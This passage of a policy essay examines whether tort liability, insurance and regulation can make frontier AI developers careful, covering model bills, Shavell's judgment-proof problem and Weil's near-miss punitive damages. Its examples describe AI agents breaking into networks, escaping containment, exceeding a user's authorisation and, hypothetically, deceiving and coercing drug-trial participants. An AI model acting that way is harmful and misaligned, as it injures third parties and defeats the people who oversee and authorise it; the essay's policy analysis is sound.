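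Outside Congress, the record is more mixed. Of five prominent measures to increase liability in Europe and California, three passed (the new Product Liability Directive, AB 316 and SB 243) and two failed (the AI Liability Directive and SB 1047). These five are not a random sample, and adding less prominent bills such as Rhode Island's would lower the success rate. But they show that legislators have been willing to expand liability when a bill updated an existing law or dealt with a narrow problem. Legislators have mostly refused to create broad new claims against AI developers.

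A count of bills also leaves out courts, which make most American tort law. Judge Conway's decision that an app could count as a product helped Megan Garcia more than AB 316 would have, because it let her product liability claims proceed. Ten states and more than a dozen private claimants have since sued OpenAI under existing laws. AI liability, measured by lawsuits, grew quickly between 2024 and 2026.

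Rulings are harder to count than statutes, and so far they have settled less. Conway's decision doesn't bind other judges, and no chatbot case appears to have reached a verdict. Courts have shown that victims can bring claims, but it isn't yet clear how often they will win. The rulings therefore weaken the claim that liability has stalled, but they have less reach than a statute that applies to every developer in a state.

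Court cases may also make new legislation more or less likely. When judges let claims proceed, opponents of a new liability law can say that existing law works. But the same lawsuits bring victims to public attention, and in California they helped build support for SB 243.

### A Congress that distrusts the president

Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, with Donald Trump still in the White House. *The Litigation State* (2010), by the political scientist Sean Farhang, offers a theory of what Congress can do when it distrusts the president. Congress usually relies on federal agencies to enforce its rules, and the president has a great deal of influence over those agencies. If Congress distrusts him, it can let private people enforce a rule in court and make suits worthwhile by providing for damages and lawyers' fees. Farhang calls this a form of insurance against a president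 who will not carry out the law.

The history supports the theory. Burbank and Farhang explain that government was often divided between 1969 and 2008, usually with a Democratic Congress facing a Republican president. In such periods, Congress passed most of the federal laws that rely on private suits, including laws on civil rights, consumer protection and the environment. Republicans have also turned to private suits. In 1964, under a Democratic president, they insisted that the Civil Rights Act let successful plaintiffs recover their lawyers' fees, partly because they feared that federal officials would enforce the law too aggressively.

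For AI, the theory predicts that a Democratic Congress will add private suits to its safety rules rather than choose suits instead. Farhang found that when Congress let private people enforce a requirement, it also gave an agency power over it 87% of the time. He also found that Congress writes more detailed rules when it relies on private suits, because it has less influence over judges than over agencies. A federal AI law of this kind might look like California's SB 243, which lists what chatbot companies must do and lets injured people sue if they don't.

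Democrats' early plans partly fit the prediction. Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026), a Reuters report, says Democrats intend to introduce bills that would require independent testing of advanced AI systems and clarify when companies are liable for harm. Representative Lori Trahan plans to pursue both, but she may use separate bills, and a general right to sue over harm differs from a right to enforce a testing requirement.

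Senator Maria Cantwell's framework fits the theory less well. It would leave safety standards to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which is part of the Commerce Department and so answers to the president. Her principles do not rule out private suits, since she had not settled the penalties. If Democrats passed a law that only the commerce secretary could enforce, the theory would have failed in this case.

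Congress could also avoid relying on the president by letting state attorneys general enforce federal rules. The AI LEAD Act would allow both this and private suits. Many attorneys general are Democrats, and ten states, both Republican and Democratic, have already sued OpenAI. Business groups might accept state enforcement more readily than suits by anyone who claims an injury, so distrust of Trump could lead to more of it without many new private claims.

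The states offer a partial test of the theory, because Democrats controlled both the legislature and the governor's office in California, New York and Illinois when those states passed their frontier safety laws. Legislators there had less reason to distrust the executive, so under the theory they should have relied on public officials for enforcement. They did in the frontier laws, but California included a private right to sue in SB 243 the same year, so distrust cannot be the only reason legislators create one.

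Republican votes for AI liability bills may be hard to find. Burbank and Farhang studied bills introduced between 1989 and 2018 that would let private parties sue and recover their lawyers' fees. By 2015–2018, Republicans in Congress supported such bills about as much as Democrats did. But the change came largely from bills on subjects such as abortion, immigration, guns and religion, and Republicans remained much more likely to oppose private suits that enforce business regulation. Josh Hawley's AI bills are therefore unusual for his party, though protecting children from chatbots may appeal to social conservatives who would reject other limits on companies.

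The theory is about how Congress designs a law, and a Democratic bill would still have to survive Trump's veto. Trump has repeatedly dismissed calls for mandatory AI rules. Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the financial firm Raymond James, said in the Reuters report carried by Claims Journal that Democrats could try to insert AI regulation into bills that Congress must pass every year, and that a crisis might build enough support to overcome the president's opposition. He thought legislation was much more likely than people expected. The administration has praised liability as an alternative to regulation, which gives Democrats an argument for including private suits in such a compromise, but it has defended only existing liability.

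## Can liability make developers of advanced AI more careful?

In Shavell's model of liability, the amount a developer can expect to save by taking a precaution is

reduction in the chance of harm × chance that victims win × the smaller of the harm and what the developer can pay

Society's saving is the reduction in the chance of harm times the whole harm.

Suppose a precaution costs $3 billion and would cut the chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe by one percentage point. It is worth $10 billion to society. A developer worth $100 billion cannot lose more than that, so even if victims were certain to win in court, the precaution would save the developer only $1 billion in expected damages. The developer would not take the precaution. Only a developer with at least $300 billion to lose would pay for it, and if victims won half the time, that threshold would rise to $600 billion.

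The same developer would have the right incentive if the danger were smaller. If the catastrophe did $50 billion of harm, the developer could pay for all of it, and the precaution would be worth $500 million both to the developer and to society. Liability therefore works until the damages are roughly large enough to bankrupt the company. Beyond that, as Weil argued in Noema, the company has no financial reason to care how much worse the harm gets.

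### What developers have to lose

Such a company is judgment-proof. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000 who causes $100,000 of damage. That person loses $30,000, the same as if the damage had been $30,000, and so takes too little care. Limited assets also encourage people to take up activities that are too dangerous to be worthwhile. An electricity company with $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, because most of the possible loss would fall on other people.

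This problem is less severe under negligence than under strict liability. Suppose the $3 billion precaution lowers the chance of the $1 trillion catastrophe from 5% to 4%. Under strict liability, it reduces the developer's expected payment only from $5 billion to $4 billion, so the developer won't buy it. Under negligence, a developer that takes the precaution owes nothing, while one that skips it expects to pay $5 billion. The developer will therefore spend the $3 billion if a court would recognise the precaution as reasonable and victims could prove that its absence caused the harm. But if the precaution lowered the chance of catastrophe from 2% to 1%, skipping it would cost only $2 billion in expected damages, and the developer would skip it under negligence too.

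Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asked which AI developers could survive a $20 billion judgment, about the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft easily could, since each had net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Start-ups such as Mistral and Cohere probably could not. OpenAI and Anthropic were harder to classify, because investors valued them highly but both were losing money, and much of their value lay in software and staff. Their survival would have depended on whether investors would put in more money after a disaster.

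Those figures date from 2025, and Anthropic is much larger now. It took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Fortune*'s report on its securities filing, but it made an operating loss and had about $895 billion in future spending commitments. If it went bankrupt, suppliers with claims under those commitments could compete with victims for its assets, as other creditors are competing with injured users in Character.AI's case.

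A company's stock market value also overstates what victims could collect after a catastrophe, since customers and investors might leave at once. If the business would collapse even without liability, its owners already have a reason to be careful, and the threat of damages adds little.

### Strict liability for catastrophes

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the law professor Keith Porcaro proposed in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (2026) that companies be strictly liable for advanced AI, as they are for blasting with dynamite. Porcaro reasons that developers cannot remove all the risk to other people's computer systems, however careful they are. Strict liability would also spare judges and juries from deciding what reasonable care means in a research field few of them understand. Porcaro concedes that courts have traditionally reserved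 this doctrine for activities that threaten injury or property damage. The dental clinic whose forty computers an AI agent destroyed might meet that test, but a company that lost only data or money might not.

A legislature could settle the question by statute. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model state bill, would declare frontier AI development abnormally dangerous and make developers strictly liable for "catastrophic harm". The bill defines this as at least 100 deaths, at least 500 substantial injuries or illnesses, more than $1 billion of property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. Deaths and injuries count toward these thresholds whether they happen in one event or over 12 months, so a developer whose models caused 100 separate deaths in a year could be liable for all of them.

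The bill covers developers that have used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations in a training run. It applies to development and training as well as release, so it would cover an agent that escaped during testing, which product liability law probably doesn't. If several frontier developers contributed to a model, victims could collect full damages from any one of them. Businesses that merely use the model would be exempt from liability under the bill, and a developer could not use a contract to shift its damages to them.

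The Illinois bill that OpenAI supported would have drawn a similar line to shield developers from claims over catastrophes, whereas the model bill would make claims easier to win at about that point.

According to the Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), victims cannot prove negligence when the evidence is locked inside a few companies' laboratories. Strict liability would raise their chance of winning. If that chance rose from 50% to 100%, the precaution against a $50 billion catastrophe would save the developer $500 million instead of $250 million. In the $1 trillion case, the saving would rise from $500 million to only $1 billion, still too little to justify spending $3 billion. The bill leaves this problem unsolved because it does not require developers to carry insurance or hold a minimum amount of assets.

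Strict liability under the bill could even weaken the incentive to take care in some cases. The bill preserves negligence claims, but a careful developer would no longer escape liability for a catastrophe. In the example where the precaution lowers the risk from 5% to 4%, a developer worth $100 billion would buy it under negligence because that would remove all its liability. Under the bill, the precaution would reduce the developer's expected liability only from $5 billion to $4 billion, so the developer would skip it. This objection assumes that victims would win at least 60% of negligence cases. If the institute is right that they could seldom prove negligence, the developer would skip the precaution under either rule, but strict liability would at least make it pay for the harm.

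The Future of Life Institute's other model bill, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, covers smaller harms. It would classify frontier models as products and treat their developers as manufacturers. In deciding whether a model was defective, a court would consider its safety testing, its protection against theft and misuse, and whether people could realistically have stopped it in time. The dental clinic could sue under this bill, but it would have to prove a defect. A business that deployed the model could also be liable, so the freight company whose backlog the agent was clearing might have to defend itself.

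### Making companies pay for near misses

Weil has proposed a way to deter harms too large for any company to pay for. The Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* describes his framework as a combination of strict liability, insurance requirements that rise with a model's dangerous capabilities, and punitive damages. Courts would award the punitive damages when a smaller accident revealed that a developer had also risked a catastrophe.

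Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives the example of an AI system that runs a trial of a risky drug. When too few patients volunteer, the system deceives and coerces people into taking part, and some of them fall ill and sue. The developer presumably thought it had trained the system to behave honestly. The developer was lucky to discover its mistake this way, since a more capable system with the same fault might have done far worse. Weil would make the developer pay for the risk of that greater harm as well as for the patients' injuries.

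The punitive damages for one plaintiff would be

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

Here N is the expected harm that no court could make the developer pay for, CP is the plaintiff's ordinary compensation, and CT is the total expected harm from the system that courts could compensate. The last fraction adjusts for how much precautions against the plaintiff's kind of injury would also reduce the catastrophic risk. If precautions that halved that kind of injury would also halve the catastrophic risk, EP is 1. If they would cut the catastrophic risk by only 10%, EP is 0.2. EA is the same measure averaged across all the compensable harms.

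Suppose the agent that wrecked the clinic's computers had a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $2 trillion in harm that nobody could pay for, so N is $2 billion. If the clinic's loss is $200,000 out of $100 million in compensable harm, and its injury is as informative about the larger risk as the average injury, the clinic receives $4 million in punitive damages. If its injury is half as informative, the clinic receives $2 million.

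The formula would reward a developer for a precaution that reduced the catastrophic risk, even if it prevented no ordinary accidents. But juries would need to estimate probabilities that experts cannot agree on. In Weil's drug trial example, the system creates a 1-in-a-million chance of human extinction. If eight billion lives are valued at $10 million each, the total punitive damages would be $80 billion. If the chance were 1 in 10 million, they would be $8 billion. Weil suggests using safety tests to assess whether a model could cause each kind of catastrophe and how likely that would be. Such tests can show that a model is dangerous, but it is hard to see how they could distinguish between those two probabilities.

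American constitutional law is another obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. The clinic's $4 million would be 20 times its compensation. Many states also allow punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct. A legislature could relax that requirement, but it could not override the constitutional limit.

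The developer's limited assets can also become a problem again if near misses are rare. In the $1 trillion example, a developer worth $100 billion leaves $900 billion unpaid. With a 2% chance of the catastrophe, the expected unpaid harm is $18 billion, which the developer could pay after a near miss. But if a near miss had only a 10% chance of happening, the award would have to be $180 billion for the expected payment to equal $18 billion, and that is more than the developer is worth. Weil (2024) acknowledges in *The limits of liability* that the method fails when a catastrophe is unlikely to give any warning.

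Companies might also focus on preventing embarrassing small accidents and leave the larger danger in place. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil accepts this concern and replies that the formula should give heavy weight to how closely each accident is related to the catastrophic risk. That depends on juries being able to estimate how close the relationship is.

### When insurance makes companies safer

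Compulsory insurance would let victims collect more than the developer owns. It could also make the developer pay for its risks through a yearly premium instead of only after an accident. A judgment-proof company has little reason to buy such insurance voluntarily. If Shavell's person with $30,000 bought $100,000 of cover, 70% of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on victims.

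In Shavell's model, the insurance requirement would lead a company to take the right amount of care if its insurer could observe precautions and charge less for them. Otherwise, a fully insured company has no financial reason to take any precautions. For example, an electricity company with $200 million might pay for better training to protect its own money, but stop once a $1 billion policy covered the damage.

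A government could instead require developers to own a minimum amount of assets. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that financial requirements can exclude companies whose activities would have been worthwhile. A start-up might be able to afford an insurance premium based on the expected cost of its accidents without owning enough to pay for the worst accident.

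Weil thinks insurers would be better safety inspectors than auditors whom developers choose and pay, because an insurer that underestimates a risk has to pay claims. In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026), he points to American car insurers, which fund an institute that tests how well vehicles avoid hitting pedestrians. An AI insurer could similarly charge more for models that are hard to evaluate, and reassess a developer when it began a large training run or released a model for download.

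He also answers the objection that insurers have too little experience of AI accidents to set prices. Insurers covered satellite launches before they had data on satellite losses, and formed pools to insure nuclear reactors before any reactor had melted down. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018. Insurers can add a margin for uncertainty, although a price high enough to protect an insurer may be a poor guide to which precautions work.

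Insurance against cyberattacks has a less encouraging record. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) argue in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* that it did little to make companies more secure. Insurers lacked data because companies were not generally required to report attacks other than breaches of personal data. Insurers relied on questionnaires that missed technical details, and often set premiums by a customer's revenue or industry, so a company that improved its security might pay no less. In 2019 and 2020, an unexpected surge in ransomware claims led insurers to double or triple many customers' premiums.

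Some insurers' lawyers discouraged investigators from recording what had gone wrong, in case victims used the information in court. Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurers to behave similarly, helping developers avoid liability without making their models safer.

Unlike cyber insurers, insurers of frontier AI would have only a few developers to inspect, so one with billions of dollars at stake could afford to place specialists inside each developer. But competition could still reward lax inspection. Cyber insurers kept using questionnaires partly because customers disliked more intrusive checks. For this reason Trout, who works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, prefers a single specialised insurer, ideally one that the developers own jointly. It would cover only catastrophic risks, and the law would forbid a developer from meeting the insurance requirement through an insurance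 company of its own. Weil relies more on competition to produce accurate prices, but the experience with cyber insurance supports Trout.

The market has not produced such cover by itself. Trout finds that ordinary business policies generally exclude war, nuclear harm and failures of critical infrastructure, and limit the payout for any one claim. By late 2025 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, was introducing exclusions for generative AI. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, wants government action to develop an AI insurance market because businesses may hesitate to use AI without one. Exclusions leave a developer's own money at risk, which might make a rich company more careful but does not deter a company that could not pay damages.

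Even a well-designed insurance requirement would not solve the $1 trillion problem. If the developer worth $100 billion bought $20 billion of cover, and the insurer took the precaution into account, the premium would fall by $200 million. The precaution would then save the developer $1.2 billion in total, much less than its $3 billion cost. Insurance would do more for a start-up worth $1 billion whose model might cause $20 billion of harm. Full cover would raise the value of the same one-point reduction in risk from $10 million to $200 million.

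Insurance also depends on liability. If victims have no legal claim, a liability insurer has nothing to pay and no reason to inspect the companies it insures. *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (Weil and Arnold, 2025) criticised a draft California report for suggesting that insurance alone would make companies bear the cost of their risks.

### Sharing the bill among developers

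The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 offers a way to cover nuclear accidents beyond what one operator could insure. An operator now carries about $500 million of private insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, the owners of all US reactors contribute up to roughly $160 million per reactor, which brings the total to about $16 billion. Weil suggests a similar arrangement in which every frontier AI developer would pay part of the cost of a catastrophe that any of them caused.

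Suppose five developers, each worth $100 billion, were all liable for the $1 trillion catastrophe. The $3 billion precaution would save each of them $1 billion, or $5 billion altogether. The developer that had to take the precaution still wouldn't want to pay for it alone, but its four rivals would gain by sharing the cost or pressing it to act. To do so, they would need to inspect one another's models and negotiate over safety, which could expose trade secrets and raise antitrust concerns. A joint insurer could inspect the models for them.

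The act also limits the nuclear industry's total liability. Operators therefore have less reason to prevent damage above the limit, and Congress would have to decide whether to compensate the remaining victims. An AI pool could omit the limit, but a large enough disaster would still exhaust it. Weil cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, far more than any private pool could pay.

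Governments could cover part of the remaining loss, as the United States does for terrorism under a programme that limits total payments to $100 billion a year. This would help victims, but it would make developers more careful only if they paid premiums that reflected their own risk.

### Evidence from medicine, driving and manufacturing

Most of the evidence that liability changes behaviour comes from accidents that happen often enough for researchers to count them. Zabinski and Black (2022), in *The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law*, studied five American states that limited malpractice damages for pain and suffering between 2003 and 2005. Harm to patients that good care can often prevent gradually rose in those states' hospitals, relative to hospitals in other states. This suggests that the threat of damages had been making the hospitals more careful.

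*Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?* (Frakes and Jena, 2016) found little sign that limits on damages made care worse. But care seemed to improve where the law replaced a standard based on local practice with a higher national one. If that is right, the standard courts apply can matter more than the amount they award. This favours AI liability laws that give developers a clear standard to meet.

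Research on drivers is also divided. Some American states adopted "no-fault" laws, under which injured people claim from their own insurers and can sue the other driver only in limited cases. Cohen and Dehejia (2004), in *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities*, compared states between 1970 and 1998 and estimated that these laws increased deaths by about 6%. Loughran (2001), in a RAND study, found no significant effect on accidents. Drivers already have a strong reason to avoid crashes, because they could be hurt themselves. AI developers usually face no such danger from their products, so liability might affect them more than it affects drivers.

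Liability can also encourage companies to develop safer products. *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (Viscusi and Moore, 1993) compared American manufacturers with different liability costs. Average liability costs raised research spending relative to sales by about 15%, but very high costs reduced innovation. Frontier AI developers are very different from average manufacturers, and nobody knows at what level liability would start to reduce their innovation. Still, the result weakens the general claim that liability stifles innovation, an objection that Kevin Frazier raises and *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) disputes.

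But a supplier may leave a risky market instead of becoming more careful. *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2022) examined American companies that supplied plastics for medical implants. After lawsuits over implants increased the suppliers' risk, innovation in implants fell sharply compared with other medical devices. An AI developer might refuse to sell its models to hospitals if those sales earned little and it could owe large damages. It might also offer medical services itself, to control how people used the model and keep more of the profit. *Strict liability is gaining traction* (Kahn, 2026) lists such competition with customers as a possible downside of strict liability.

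The evidence on companies that cannot pay for the harm they cause applies most directly to AI. *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards* (Ringleb and Wiggins, 1990) estimated that attempts to avoid liability increased the number of small American corporations by roughly 20% between 1967 and 1980. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) studied a Texas rule that made it harder for oil and gas producers to escape clean-up costs through bankruptcy. Small producers' environmental records improved substantially, and much of their production moved to larger companies with better records. Requiring AI developers to show that they can pay could similarly make them more careful and concentrate AI in fewer companies.

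These studies support using liability against frequent or moderately large harms, such as bad medical advice from chatbots and computer break-ins by AI agents. They provide much less evidence about whether liability would prevent an AI-assisted pandemic, because none of them examines an unprecedented kind of disaster.

### Combining lawsuits with rules

A regulator could solve the $1 trillion problem by ordering the developer to take the $3 billion precaution, regardless of how much the developer owned. But the regulator would have to know that the precaution existed and was worth its cost, and a developer that obeyed would not pay for the remaining risk. Liability can partly correct both weaknesses.

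Liability and safety rules also work together when companies cannot predict what courts will require. Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, show that negligence liability alone is then inefficient, and that safety rules can correct the problem. A developer might take too little care in the hope that a court would accept it. A rule can set a minimum, while the threat of a lawsuit encourages the developer to do more. The regulator should therefore set a lower standard than it would if nobody could sue. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998), in a paper of the same title, found that the argument needed one further assumption, which they considered mild.

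A regulator might require every AI developer to test whether its agents break into other people's networks, but it need not specify every safeguard that should follow. A developer that found a problem would still have to decide how to isolate the agent, and could face a negligence claim if it chose badly. This leaves the technical decisions to the company, which knows the most about its model, but doesn't rely on the company's goodwill.

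Shavell also concluded in *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* that using both is generally better than using one. In *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation*, D'Antoni and Tabbach add another reason to use both, since money cannot fully compensate people for death or serious injury.

Rules can also give victims the evidence they need. Suppose the developer of the agent that wrecked the dental clinic's computers had published a safety framework, as California's SB 53 requires of large developers, and had promised to test agents for hacking before release. If its records showed that it had skipped the test, the clinic could argue that the developer recognised the danger and did not take a precaution that it considered reasonable itself. An earlier incident report about a similar agent would help show that the damage was foreseeable. The clinic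 would still have to prove that the test would have prevented the damage.

The agent's records could help with that. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, proposes that courts use the log of an agent's instructions, plans and actions to find where it departed from what its user had authorised. In one of Yao's cases, a man asked an agent to arrange meetings at the Davos conference, and while he slept it agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs for a sponsorship. In the clinic's case, a log might show that the freight company asked the agent only to clear the backlog, and that the agent chose to attack another network.

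A developer could keep poor records to avoid creating such evidence. The Future of Life Institute's product liability bill would require developers to preserve test results, logs and incident reports for at least six years. If records were missing, the court could assume they would have counted against the developer. Developers might also make vaguer promises in their safety frameworks, unless the law set minimum contents for those frameworks.

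Incident reports could also improve insurance. Schwarcz and Wolff favour reporting rules over broader liability because insurers and regulators both need data on what goes wrong. They point out that the American government left cyber insurers to collect such data for two decades, without success. If they are right, reporting rules should come before an insurance requirement, or at least at the same time.

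Scholars still disagree about whether liability should be the main method of governing advanced AI. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung give tort law a secondary role. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replies that liability directly addresses the main problem, that developers impose risks on other people. His argument is strongest where developers can pay and regulators don't know which precautions work. It is weakest for the largest catastrophes, because the developer would pay for only a small part of the harm. Neither position supports the Trump administration's use of liability as a reason to avoid regulation. Marcus (2026), in *Liability, regulation, and AI’s new false dichotomy*, criticises the administration's argument but supports liability for AI companies.

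### Racing, open models and delay

Competition between developers can raise the cost of a precaution. If a three-month safety test costs $500 million and lets a rival take $5 billion of business, the test is financially worthwhile only if it reduces the damages the developer expects to pay by more than $5.5 billion. Liability that applies to every developer reduces this problem, because the rival also has to pay for harm it causes, but there is still a reward for being first. A rule that makes all developers run the same test could do more, since none would lose business to a competitor that skipped it.

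Liability also gives companies too little reason to fund safety research that their rivals can copy. Weil accepts this limit and suggests prizes and public subsidies. A court also could not realistically hold a leading developer liable for publishing research that helped its competitors catch up and so made everyone hurry.

Models that anyone can download raise a different problem because the developer cannot recall them after release. The Future of Life Institute's strict liability bill would hold the developer responsible for five years for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes involving the model or versions others build from it. This could stop some companies from releasing useful models. Supporters can reply that a company should consider the danger most carefully before a decision it cannot reverse.

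The bill would do little about a foreign developer with no assets in the United States. Companies could also move abroad to avoid strict laws, but they would still be exposed wherever they had offices, data centres or other property. Weil proposes treaties under which countries would enforce each other's court judgments. These would help only if the countries with leading developers signed them, and China has little obvious reason to let American courts decide what its companies owe.

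Delay weakens deterrence even when a victim eventually wins. A company that values money 10% less for each year of delay would treat a $1 billion judgment payable in eight years as a cost of about $430 million today. Executives who expect AI to transform the economy within two or three years may discount the judgment much more. Insurance premiums would make the company pay part of the cost earlier, and safety rules can apply before a model is released.

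Governments are harder to deter with lawsuits. The law often protects them from claims, and Weil notes that officials respond more to political pressure than to damages paid from public funds. If a government took over the leading AI laboratories, liability would have much less influence over how they trained and used their models.

Liability is least useful against a disaster that leaves no working courts. Weil replies that many precautions against smaller accidents, such as closer monitoring of agents and stronger containment during tests, would also reduce the largest risks. The Hugging Face attack supports his argument about escaping agents, because it involved weakened safeguards and failed containment. The argument is less convincing for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. Before someone used it to start a pandemic, such a model might cause no smaller accidents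 for victims to sue over or insurers to price.
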